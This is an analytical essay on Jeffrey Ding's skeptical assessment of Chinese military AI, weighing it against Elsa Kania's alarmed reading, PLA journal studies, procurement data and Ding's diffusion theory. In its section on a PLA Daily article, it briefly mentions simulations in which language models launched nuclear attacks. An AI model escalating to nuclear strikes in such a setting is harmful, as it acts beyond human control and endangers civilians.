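# Jeffrey Ding and the skeptical view of Chinese military AI

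## The alarmed reading and Ding's 2018 reply

Since 2017, American officials and analysts have disagreed about what China wants from artificial intelligence (AI) and how close it is to getting it. Many hold the alarmed reading, that China's national AI plan and its officers' articles about future war show an aggressive drive for military superiority that is largely working and may put China ahead of the United States. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is one of the skeptics, researchers who think the alarmed reading overstates China's intentions, its capabilities, or both.

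China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. PLA writers describe today's wars as "informatized", with information technology at their center, and expect the next stage to be "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI will be just as central. The term covers drones and robots, as well as software that sifts intelligence and advises commanders. Elsa Kania traced the idea through Chinese journals, news reports and patents in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), while she was an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

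The civilian government set out its own ambitions on July 20, 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) called it a "seminal document". Its goal is to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry producing RMB 1 trillion (about $150 billion). Kania notes that the plan also lists military uses: support for commanders' decisions, war-gaming and simulation, and equipment.

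Civil-military integration is the sharing of research, technology, facilities and money between a country's defense and commercial industries. Military-civil fusion is China's national strategy for it. Kania noted in a June 2017 article for The Strategy Bridge that a new commission led by President Xi Jinping directs the effort.

### The case for alarm

Kania's argument starts from the PLA's failure to keep pace when the US military took up precision weapons, stealth and networked command. Kania finds that PLA strategists fear AI will open another "generational gap". Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, director of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, warned in March 2017, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" He also used a Chinese expression from driving, overtaking on a bend. If AI changes what wins wars, decades of American investment in older technologies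 will protect the United States less, and a latecomer can pass it.

Since the 1990s the PLA has also worked on "trump card" weapons, which exploit weak points in American battle networks instead of matching American forces ship for ship. Kania predicts that this thinking "will likely persist in the PLA's approach to AI". Her example is a swarm of cheap drones that saturates an aircraft carrier's defenses.

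Kania also thinks military-civil fusion gives China a structural advantage, because private companies now lead AI research. The speech-recognition company iFlytek has held a license to do business with the PLA since 2014. The Pentagon has to persuade companies to work with it, and some are reluctant. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, reportedly made a ban on military use of its research a condition of its sale to Google. She expects fewer constraints on the Chinese side, too. Some PLA authors foresee a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for human minds and commanders must leave individual decisions to machines. American officials were promising in those years to keep humans in charge of lethal force, while Kania found little discussion of legal or ethical limits in PLA writing.

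China had hardware as well as theory. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew a swarm of 67 small fixed-wing drones in November 2016 and one of 119 in June 2017. A team at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology reportedly finished an AI-assisted command system by December 2015, and some units received it, at least as an experiment. Kania concluded that the US military must recognize the PLA as "a true peer competitor".

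At a CNAS conference on November 1, 2017, Eric Schmidt said the Defense Innovation Board's most important recommendation was that the Defense Department catch up in AI, according to Garamone (2017), in *America in Danger of Losing Lead in AI, Innovation Board Chair Says*. Schmidt chaired the board, which advises the Pentagon, and was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He expected China to close the American lead quickly, and the NZ Herald quoted him as saying that "in five years we'll kind of be at the same level, possibly".

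Schmidt also called for a national AI strategy. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, told Breaking Defense that the speech reminded him of Nikita Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations (*Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now*, 2017). The headline refers to the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into a space race. Work did not want to wait for a similar shock, because by then "we will be too far behind" (HotHardware, *Google's Schmidt Agrees An AI Race 'Sputnik Moment' Looms Near*). By the end of the month he thought the moment had arrived, according to Cohen's CNN article *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* (2017). Gregory Allen, another CNAS fellow, called Schmidt's speech a "wake-up call".

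Kania hedged more than that language suggests. She wrote that the PLA had no formal AI strategy that she could find and no "coherent, consensus set of ideas" about AI in war. It was still at an early stage of speculation and experiment, with a tendency toward "perhaps irrational enthusiasm". She could not judge how sophisticated the drone swarms or the command system were. Fusion had often been "far from reality", because the PLA preferred to buy from the established defense industry and private firms struggled to meet its standards. She called her own analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative". The evidence for a peer competitor was mostly evidence of intent, research and demonstrations, which supported a reasonable case about where the PLA was heading but showed much less about what it could do in 2017.

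### Deciphering China's AI Dream

Ding came to the subject as both a translator and a political scientist. He edits ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translations and links, which carried an early version of *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018), a computer scientist's lecture to China's legislators. In March 2018, while at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he published the study that made the skeptical case, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018). He drew on his own translations of Chinese policy texts, on industry statistics and on conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. He thanks Kania for comments and input, and the two disagree less about facts than the labels "alarmed" and "skeptic" might suggest.

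Ding organized the study around four beliefs he considered myths. One was that Chinese AI planning began with the State Council's plan of July 2017. He traced parts of that plan back to a 2006 science program and noted that Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan appeared. This corrects the chronology but hardly makes the effort look smaller, since a commitment with ten years of history may be more serious than a sudden one.

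His reply to the belief that one central authority directs Chinese AI is stronger. Ministries were fighting over AI. A 2016 plan had given four agencies joint charge of developing the AI industry, but the State Council's plan put the implementation office under the Ministry of Science and Technology and did not mention the other three. The industry ministry then issued its own action plan, and the number of offices involved grew to 15. Local governments and state-owned companies were running 911 investment funds for new technology firms, and none of the funds had yet successfully sold an investment. Tech companies, universities and cities all had their own interests. Kania expected the PLA's services to invoke "intelligentization" when competing for money. Plans are therefore poor evidence of what such a divided government will carry out.

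Ding's weakest reply on the military question was to the belief that China had little or no discussion of AI safety and ethics. He cited a book from the research institute of the technology company Tencent. The book discusses the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines that AI researchers drew up in 2017, and calls for "strong regulations". That is some discussion, but not much, and Ding himself gave evidence against his point. Of 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed an open letter for a ban on autonomous weapons, three worked at Chinese institutions, all at one university in Hong Kong.

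The remaining myth was that China is winning an AI arms race. Ding answered it with an index of national capability and remarked that China may define "winning" differently. But he thought China plainly aimed to lead the world in AI. The State Council wanted the core AI industry's output to reach RMB 150 billion by 2020, ten times one estimate for 2017.

Ding disputed the purpose of Chinese AI development, judging economic benefit to be "the primary, immediate driving force" behind it. China's population was aging, its leaders had growth targets to meet, and consultants expected it to gain more from AI than any other country. PwC forecast a boost of up to 26 percent to its GDP, and McKinsey thought machines could take over 51 percent of its work activities. Four months earlier, Work had cited the same 26 percent to reporters as a reason for alarm. The figure fits both arguments because it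 estimates how much China could gain, not how its leaders would use the money. AI developed for economic reasons can also have military results, since military-civil fusion is meant to let the PLA use technology that companies developed for other customers.

Ding also suggested that China was partly reacting to the United States. Two professors who advised on the State Council's plan had said their "Sputnik moment" came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The American executive who warned Washington about China in 2017 chaired the company behind AlphaGo.

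The military section is little more than a page long. Ding calls Chinese academic writing on military AI "largely abstract and speculative" and notes that most of it discusses projects of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. He cites Kania's June 2017 article for that judgment. Like Kania, he finds no consensus on AI within the PLA, and he adds that the PLA is one voice among several in a system where the Party leadership decides. He also attributes to her the claim that the PLA regards AI itself as a "trump card", which is slightly stronger than what she wrote.

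Ding differs from Kania in how he describes the likely near-term uses. He sees drone swarms and smarter missiles as fitting "more limited, defensive goals", namely offsetting American superiority in the western Pacific and protecting China's nuclear deterrent. Kania's carrier example involves the same weapons. A swarm that keeps a carrier away from the Chinese coast is defensive from Beijing's point of view, but for a US Navy that plans to operate there, it is the loss of advantage Kania was warning about. Ding himself says such weapons could challenge the American presence in the Pacific. American planners can therefore learn something about China's motive from the word "defensive", but very little about how worried they should be.

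Ding leaves the long run open, writing that AI "could revolutionize" how China fights, though the evidence had so far been more rhetorical than material. He also observes that militaries do not disclose their most sensitive AI projects, which is a good reason to distrust confident alarm and confident reassurance equally.

### The AI Potential Index

To compare the two countries as a whole, Ding built the AI Potential Index (AIPI), which estimates a country's share of world AI capability from 0 to 100. He divided capability into four "drivers" and looked for statistics that could stand in for each. When he had more than one statistic for a driver, he averaged them, and then averaged the four results.

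| Driver | What stands for it | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Share of semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Share of the world's mobile phone users | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | Share of AI experts; share of presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | Share of AI companies; two measures of investment in them | 25.9 | 41.1 |
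| AIPI | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

By this measure, China had about half the AI capability of the United States in 2018 and trailed in everything except data. When the differences between the columns are added up and China's lead in data is subtracted, the United States is ahead by about 62 points. Most of that lead is in hardware, with chips alone contributing 40 points.

One objection was already in circulation. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, held that data is the "primary means of production" in AI and would outweigh China's other weaknesses. The index allows a test of how much data would have to matter. Let each of the other drivers count once and let data count *w* times. China's total is then 20*w* plus its three other scores, which come to 48.5. The American total is 5.5*w* plus 124.6. The two countries tie when

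20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6

so that 14.5*w* = 76.1, and *w* is about 5.2. Ding reached the same place by a different route. He multiplied the data score by a factor *x* and divided the others by it, found that *x* came to about 2.29, and reported that data would have to be "over four times" as important as each other driver. The exact ratio under his method is *x* squared, again about 5.2. Put as a share, data would have to make up nearly two thirds of a country's AI capability before China drew level. Few people other than Qi Lu were likely to go that far, although Ding did cite a survey in which AI experts failed to agree on how much any of the inputs matters.

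The inputs are crude, as Ding says. He used the number of mobile phone users as a proxy for data because he could not find comparable figures for the data each country holds, but that number is close to a count of people. Half of the hardware score comes from the money raised by two Chinese and two American companies. The commercial score varies greatly from year to year. China's share of world funding for AI startups rose from 11.3 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. China's AIPI would have been 14 with the 2016 figure, and 19 with a rival estimate of total AI investment that Ding also quotes. The conference figures date from 2015. Kania reports that by the same conference's 2017 meeting, Chinese and American researchers had about the same number of accepted papers.

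All this weakens the ratio more than the ranking. Even with the full American score for research, China would reach only 22, still behind the United States, because of its low score on chips. The "about half" figure was never that firm. Ding called the index a first cut whose exact numbers mattered less than their relative sizes, and he weighted the drivers equally because he had no better rule. In June 2019 he similarly testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI.

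The index uses no data from after 2017, so it is now out of date as a measurement. Anyone who wants to know the current gap between American and Chinese AI has to compare today's models.

Even with better data, the AIPI could not settle the military dispute, because it does not count drones, trained operators, command networks or weapons in service. China's one lead, in data, may not carry over to military use. Records of what phone users buy and watch do not train a system to recognize an enemy ship, and Kania doubted that the PLA could easily collect and share the data it would need. But a country with half of its rival's AI capability might still have plenty for one task close to its own coast. Ding's figures were a fair answer to people who said in 2018 that China was already winning in AI, but testing Kania's claim about the PLA requires evidence about the PLA itself.

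## What the Chinese military's writings and purchases show

Each issue of Ding's ChinAI newsletter usually centers on one article, government white paper or blog post, which he translates in full and summarizes for English-speaking readers, as he told a McKinsey podcast. In *ChinAI Newsletter*, he calls this a bet that the best-informed people on many of these questions are Chinese and publish in Chinese. According to his takeaways in The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019), most Chinese researchers can read English and get nearly all major Western results in translation at once, but Western researchers don't have the same access to Chinese work.

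Ding had published 48 issues of his newsletter by April 2019 and reached number 358 in May 2026. Vanian (2019) called it "widely read among China and A.I. experts" in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*.

In one issue of his newsletter, Ding answered the Western belief that Chinese researchers ignore the long-term dangers of AI by featuring a piece by Zhou Zhihua, who leads a top AI team at Nanjing University. Zhou argued that researchers should not even touch "strong AI", a close equivalent of human-level general intelligence. His piece had appeared in a China Computer Federation publication that leading computer scientists write for. This refutes the claim that nobody in China worries about these dangers, but Ding said in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023) that discussions of them were less "robust and deep" there than in the West.

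For *ChinAI #144*, Ding translated an article full of Chinese jokes about facial recognition. One picture shows a street display identifying a face on a bus advertisement as a suspected lawbreaker. Another shows a school's new system labeling a dog "stranger". The pictures cast doubt on the idea that Chinese surveillance misses nothing.

Translation does not make a text reliable. *ChinAI #308* carries an essay on how the West misjudges Chinese AI, which ends by contrasting a path "captured by runaway tech capital" with one "compatible with society". The essay is advocacy, and readers learn mainly what its author wants people to believe. The newsletter also deals mostly with civilian AI. In spring 2026, Ding wrote about the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 model, cameras in university classrooms and safety tests.

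On January 12, 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, which makes one of them, Ernie Bot, fell 11.5 percent the next Monday, a loss of about HK$36 billion. The story rested on one article in a journal of command and control, and even people who had looked into it disagreed about what the researchers had done. According to Newsday, PLA researchers had asked Ernie Bot for simulated plans for Libyan troops facing an American attack. Baidu replied that they would have used the same functions as any other user, and the Post later removed its reference to a "physical link". Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the "disastrously written" paper contained no experiment on Ernie.

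### What PLA authors write

In a 2020 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Ryan Fedasiuk read 58 journal articles that PLA officers, defense engineers and academics wrote between 2016 and 2020. Reading many articles together reduces the risk of building a case on one odd paper. The writers expected AI to get better at finding, tracking and hitting targets, but they also said the PLA had too little data, too few people with the technical skills and security clearances, and too few of the advanced chips that large neural networks need.

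Fedasiuk also found that these experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or wrong projections. He compared this to Cold War fears of a "missile gap". Their overestimates weaken the evidence skeptics like best, the experts' statements that China is behind, because an expert who overrates the Americans will place China further behind than it is. Complaints about conditions in China, such as soldiers' lack of technical training, are better evidence because they don't depend on a comparison with the United States.

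Fedasiuk advised Washington to "avoid arms racing", by which he meant weighing a system's drawbacks before rushing to build it. His example was software that automatically tracks China's mobile missile launchers. He noted that Chinese experts often cite the American lead as a reason to spend more. But he also wanted to restrict the PLA's access to data, skilled people and chips, and he did not know whether China would reciprocate American restraint.

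Sam Bresnick, also at CSET, read 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these and defense-industry staff another 16. Many of the writers thought the PLA was behind the US military, although they saw AI as a chance to catch up or pass it. They worried about collecting and managing military data, building good sensors, testing new systems and keeping communications working in a major war. Many also doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for combat, and feared that it might kill civilians, hit friendly forces or escalate a conflict. Kania had found little discussion of legal or ethical limits in 2017, so either the discussion had changed or she had read different sources.

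Two of Bresnick's choices bias his results toward obstacles. He picked the 59 articles because they mention obstacles, so the only evidence they give of how common such worries were is their share of the 130 articles, somewhat under half. He also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, since openly criticizing the PLA can damage a Chinese author's career. That is a sensible way to read a cautious author, but an engineer who urges China to build better sensors may want funding to build them. Self-censorship has the opposite effect because it keeps complaints out of print, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Bresnick does not claim that his authors were right, fully informed or influential.

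*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), published by the think tank RAND, is the newest study of this kind. It covers more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers with PLA ties, as well as public statements by senior officers. The articles start in January 2024 (RAND, 2026), and the study runs to July 2025. The articles' writers want AI to improve the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, by combining information from land, sea, air and space and moving it faster. Wang and colleagues add that many PLA decision-makers "are starting to recognize" major challenges, including new weak points that an enemy could attack. The word "starting" is surprising because specialists had been listing the difficulties for years. The worry may have moved up from journal authors to people with authority,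 which would matter more than another list of problems.

Some caution about AI has appeared in official outlets. Zhang (2024), in *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, told readers of the navy's official newspaper to reject both contempt for AI and the belief that it can do everything. The article was part of a series explaining intelligentized warfare to naval personnel. It advised them on how to think about AI but did not commit the navy to anything. When Bresnick wrote in 2024, the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare.

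### What the PLA asks for

Unlike essays, purchasing records show what somebody in the PLA wanted enough to budget for. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA issued between January 2023 and December 2024. In these public notices, PLA buyers describe what they need and invite companies to bid. The team identified the requests with keyword searches and a language model, used the model to translate them, and then read a large subset by hand, consulting the original Chinese.

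Many of the requests were for ways to get around American strengths. Buyers wanted software to recognize submarines from sonar data, help torpedoes home in on their targets and calculate the orbits of satellites. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once across distances of over 200 miles. Other buyers wanted tools that predict social unrest from news and social media. Another request was for a deepfake system that could swap faces in videos and draw on a library of material in at least ten languages. Buyers also requested a good deal of more ordinary equipment, such as license-plate readers and programs that forecast tides and fog.

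Most of the projects had small budgets, and many suppliers had only three to six months to finish. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is trying out many prototypes, probably with low expectations for each. Some requests called for DeepSeek's models. In 2023, the year DeepSeek was founded, Ding called overestimating Chinese AI the most consistent Western misconception and estimated that China's language models were one and a half to two years behind, a gap that Chinese labs soon narrowed.

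The requests also show that Ding's 2018 description of Chinese military AI writing as "largely abstract and speculative" is out of date, because officers have since written detailed specifications. One buyer wanted cameras that could identify a face turned 60 degrees away with up to 97 percent accuracy.

The total of 9,000 is less impressive than it sounds, however, because the team's definition of "AI-related" includes data collection, virtual reality and hardware that might support AI. They did not count requests by purpose, because many were too vague or covered several purposes. In the space requests, they could not always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, and the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects. They generally included the doubtful cases. The original notices are no longer online and the team does not cite them individually,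 so outsiders cannot easily check how the team interpreted them.

The biggest limitation is that Probasco and colleagues studied requests, and do not know which projects produced something that worked or whether any unit adopted the results. Reuters reviewed Chinese papers, patents and tenders in 2025 and could not establish whether all the products existed, according to the Taipei Times (2025). It did find the PLA and its affiliates still using and seeking chips from the American company Nvidia, including models under US export controls. CSET's researchers also found requests for American-designed chips. This suggests that the chip shortage Fedasiuk described persists, since an army with enough good Chinese chips would have less reason to look for restricted foreign ones.

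Secrecy also limits what skeptics can conclude. CSET's collection contains no classified documents and no requests for major weapons systems, so if an advanced weapon doesn't appear in it, that is not evidence that the PLA lacks one.

### "The PLA is delivering"

In March 2026, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul presented their research to a wider audience in the Foreign Affairs article *China's AI Arsenal* (2026). They wrote that state media may oversell Chinese systems, but "the PLA is delivering". Fourteen months earlier, Bresnick had published *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024) in the same magazine.

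He had changed his emphasis and his view of China's pace. The 2024 study was about what Chinese experts found difficult. In 2026 he and his co-authors described a "whole-of-force transformation" and expected China to keep the gap between the two militaries narrow. They also argued that obstacles might matter less because an army that runs many cheap, quick trials learns from the failures, and so can improve even if some of the systems never work.

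The 2026 article describes most of the same obstacles as the 2024 study. The PLA lacks many of the data sets it needs, such as classified images of military equipment and recordings of radar signals. It has little combat experience and still has to fit AI into its forces and operations. According to the article, the United States has critical advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience. Unreliable advice from machines also remains a concern. Chinese experts in the 2024 study saw untrustworthy AI as a reason for caution, but the 2026 article warns that leaders who distrust their own officers may be tempted to rely on it anyway.

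*China's AI Arsenal* uses the word "delivering", which is fair for the pace of the PLA's experiments but too strong for what the PLA can now do in combat. Directly after the word, the paper cites drone swarms that the PLA is still developing, and robot dogs and humanoid robots that it is asking manufacturers for. A month earlier, the same three researchers had written that they could not "ascertain the extent to which the PLA is successfully adopting these technologies". The paper's firmer claims are that China has already placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space to monitor undersea activity, and that PLA personnel train with AI simulations. A parade in September 2025 also featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous jets designed to fly beside piloted aircraft. Some hardware therefore exists, but a parade cannot show how well a jet flies itself or how many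 units have one.

The 2024 and 2026 findings are more compatible than the two Foreign Affairs titles suggest. Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese experts complained about sensors and data handling. In 2023 and 2024, PLA buyers were looking for better sensors and for software to combine the sensors' data. The requests are therefore evidence that the PLA had a weakness and was trying to fix it, but they don't show how much progress it has made.

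### Two readings of one article

On January 21, 2025, the PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, printed "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI on a par with human intelligence. Hu has held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. In one passage, Rong and Hu argue that AGI would favor the attacker, so that "the optimal defensive strategy becomes striking first". They say this would upset the balance between offense and defense and make war more likely.

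A senior figure wrote this article for a newspaper whose editors check its contents against the official line, and an alarmed reader can find a case for preemptive attack in it. The writer also urges the PLA to make AGI a priority and to guard against an enemy's surprise attack with it. On the alarmed reading, officers who believe that whoever strikes first wins are preparing to strike first.

The same passage presents striking first as a danger. It comes from a discussion of whether AGI would make wars rarer, where the authors argue that AGI could bring new uncertainty and overconfidence. Elsewhere they mention simulations in which language models launched nuclear attacks, and insist that AI must stay under human control. Much of this resembles what American arms-control journals publish.

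The skeptical reading is the better interpretation of the sentence, since Rong and Hu are describing a trap and do not recommend walking into it. It is weaker as reassurance, because people who fear a surprise attack may build weapons as fast as people planning one, and Rong and Hu want the PLA to study AGI closely so that it does not fall behind. The article is an opinion piece in a regular column on future war. It shows that officers at a leading military university can publicly discuss losing control of AI, but not what the Central Military Commission has decided.

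### Evidence that would separate the readings

The Pentagon's December 23, 2025, report on China's military covers information operations that could support a campaign against Taiwan. In it, the Pentagon wrote that China "seeks to develop methods to better implement information warfare", according to DefenseScoop (2025). That again describes an aim, but other evidence on influence operations goes further. An earlier Pentagon document presented generative AI as a possible remedy for a Chinese weakness in producing content, CSET found the PLA asking for deepfake systems, and Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Beijing already uses generative AI in campaigns aimed at Taiwan. For drone swarms and command software, the public evidence mostly does not go beyond requests or demonstrations.

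Later purchases could supply some of the missing evidence. Many of the projects in CSET's collection were due within six months, so the successful ones should have led to larger orders by now. If the notices from 2025 and 2026 include many repeat orders, and ordinary units receive the equipment, the case for alarm will be much stronger. If the notices are mainly for new, small trials, the skeptics' case will be much stronger, though the PLA may have moved its best projects out of public view.

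Exercises would test whether the writers Bresnick studied are right to worry about communications. A swarm following a rehearsed route on a clear day proves little. It would be much stronger evidence if regular crews could still use the swarm while an opposing team jammed their signals, especially if the exercise were repeated with different units.

Official doctrine would reveal more about the PLA's intentions than essays do, because commanders have to train by it. If doctrine let machines choose targets once combat becomes too fast for people, that would confirm the prediction of the PLA authors whom Kania read in 2017. A requirement that an officer approve each strike would suggest that the cautious authors had won the argument inside the PLA.

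## Whether China can spread AI through its economy and armed forces

A prototype changes little in a war until ordinary units have it, know how to use it and can get it repaired. Ding thinks China is worse at spreading inventions than at producing them. He distinguishes innovation capacity, a state's ability to produce inventions new to the world, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread and adopt inventions widely. A country has a diffusion deficit if its diffusion capacity is well below what its innovation capacity would suggest.

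### Why spread can matter more than invention

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, improves over time and has uses across the whole economy, but its benefits come slowly. In a draft of *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) give the example of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which required better machine tools and a new way of distributing power around the plant. A country therefore needs competent engineers in every industry, and training them takes longer than buying motors.

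Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) applies this to three industrial revolutions. He told the podcast host Kaiser Kuo that the channels between a country's Silicon Valleys and its "Iowa Cities", named after the town where he grew up, are what count (Kuo, *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, 2025). One of his cases is Japan, whose companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s and which many people expected to overtake the United States. But American universities were producing many computer science graduates, and computers spread faster and further through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) reports that even in 2000–05, the American rate of computer use was nearly double Japan's.

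The journal Asia Policy published four reviews of the book and a reply from Ding in October 2025 (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*). David Kang, a specialist in East Asian politics, offered a simpler explanation than Ding's, that Japan failed to catch up because it was too small. China has four times as many people as the United States, so its economy can match the US economy with a quarter of the output per person.

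Ding replied that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He wrote that Japan's output per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent, while China's total output is now at about 65 percent. The two Japanese figures are inconsistent, because Japan had about half the American population, so 85 percent of American output per person would have made its economy about 42 percent as large. The 85 percent probably comes from a comparison that adjusts for local prices, and the 71 percent from one that uses market exchange rates. Adjusted for prices, China's economy is already bigger than the American one. Ding is right that Chinese workers produce much less on average than American workers, and he and Dafoe cite research on hundreds of battles and wars in which countries with more productive economies tended to fight better. But Kang is right that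 China is a much larger challenger than Japan ever was, and the government of a large economy can spend part of its output on a few military priorities.

Kang also cited an awkward figure from Ding's own book. Between 1978 and 2007, 78 percent of China's growth came from higher productivity rather than more workers, more investment or better education. Some of that reflects farmers moving into factories, but to grow this way for three decades China must also have adopted a lot of technology that others had invented.

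Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, asked whether AI might replace workers so quickly that it drives its own spread. In Ding's theory, how widely a technology spreads depends on the supply of trained people. If AI systems can do much of the work of the engineers who would otherwise install and adapt them, a shortage of engineers will hold China back less than it would have with electricity or computers. Ding did not address this in his reply, and it may be the most serious problem for his forecast.

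### The deficit in numbers

*The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (Ding, 2024) argues that most assessments of China's rise count new inventions and neglect their spread. Ding gave his main figures to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in February 2023, in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries published by a United Nations agency, into two groups. Research spending by a country's top companies, for example, counts toward innovation capacity, and links between businesses and universities count toward diffusion capacity. He then averaged each country's world rank in each group.

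| Average world rank (lower is better) | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China ranks almost level with the United States in innovation but about 20 places behind it in diffusion. The United States also ranks 15 places lower in diffusion than in innovation, so by this method it has a diffusion deficit too. China's drop is 33 places, and only the difference of about 18 is evidence of a problem specific to China. Averaging ranks also hides how far apart countries are, since 20 places can separate countries that are nearly equal.

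Ding also cited China's rank on a 2017 index of access to and use of information technology, where it came 83rd in the world, 67 places below the United States. He noted that China had spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very successfully, but that its businesses were slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial robots and factory software. He also noted that in 2020–21, 29 Chinese universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American universities. Between 2015 and 2019, American companies and universities co-wrote more than twice as many AI papers as Chinese ones did.

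Some of this is now out of date. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of that year's world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Even allowing for the huge manufacturing workforce it has to equip, its adoption of robots can no longer fairly be called "slow." The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about twice as many as six months earlier. That is less of a problem for Ding, who had already granted that China is good at spreading consumer products. The State Council has also made diffusion an explicit aim. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of 70 percent uptake for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, although companies may not meet it.

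In their March 2025 Sinica conversation, Kuo asked Ding whether China's powerful technology companies and its enthusiasm for open-source AI might be closing the deficit. When a company like DeepSeek lets anyone download a model, factories in both China and the United States can adapt it without paying for a license, so open models may raise adoption in both countries without changing the gap much.

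In October 2025 Ding still thought the United States was "well positioned to win" the race to spread AI. He also warned Washington against turning away Chinese students, who add to the American supply of AI engineers. He cited his book as evidence of the American advantage, but it came out before the AI Plus plan and DeepSeek's breakthrough. He may well be right, but he offered no newer adoption figures, and his published indicators are too old to show whether the gap has since narrowed.

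### What electricity did for armies

Ding told the commission that his testimony had "less bearing" on military power than on economic growth. He makes his military argument in *Engines of Power*, which he wrote with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at the AI company DeepMind. They expect a general-purpose technology to change armies in many small ways and after a long delay, partly by making a country's factories more productive.

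Armies and navies slowly gained searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of their guns, not the electric rays that people in the 1890s had predicted would revolutionize war. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Civilian industry also outbid the services for skilled people. The US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month in the years before the First World War, when civilians with similar skills could make about $100.

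Ding and Dafoe compare Britain, which had a strong electrical industry, with Russia, which did not. By their calculation, Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. The Russian army tried to make up for this by paying for research, training scientists and subsidizing domestic companies, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But Russian industry relied on imports for important parts and could not replace them when the war cut off supply. At Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans had access to Russian messages and marching orders, and captured 100,000 men.

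To check whether Russia failed at electrification simply because it was poor or badly organized, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a new technology of the same period with few civilian uses. Russia did much better with submarines. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912, and one class of its boats sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, compared with 15 for the British submarines there.

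The submarine comparison strengthens their theory, but it also supports the alarmed view of Chinese military AI. A country that could not electrify its army still built a specialized weapon that did real damage in nearby seas. Kania fears a similar weapon, a drone swarm that keeps American carriers away from the Chinese coast. If the swarm works, the PLA's poor logistics software will do little to protect the carriers.

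Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter most in communications, intelligence, logistics and support for commanders' decisions. They think it will take much longer to transform military power than the ten to twenty years some have forecast. They admit that they studied a single case and that AI differs from electricity in important ways, such as being able to act on its own. The comparison between Tsarist Russia and China is also loose, because Russia had no leading electrical companies, while China has Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. But China is weak in advanced chips, and the PLA's continued search for Nvidia products resembles Russia's reliance on foreign transformers. By Ding and Dafoe's reasoning, the PLA stands to gain a good deal from AI if it can draw on China's civilian companies.

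### Whether the PLA can draw on civilian companies

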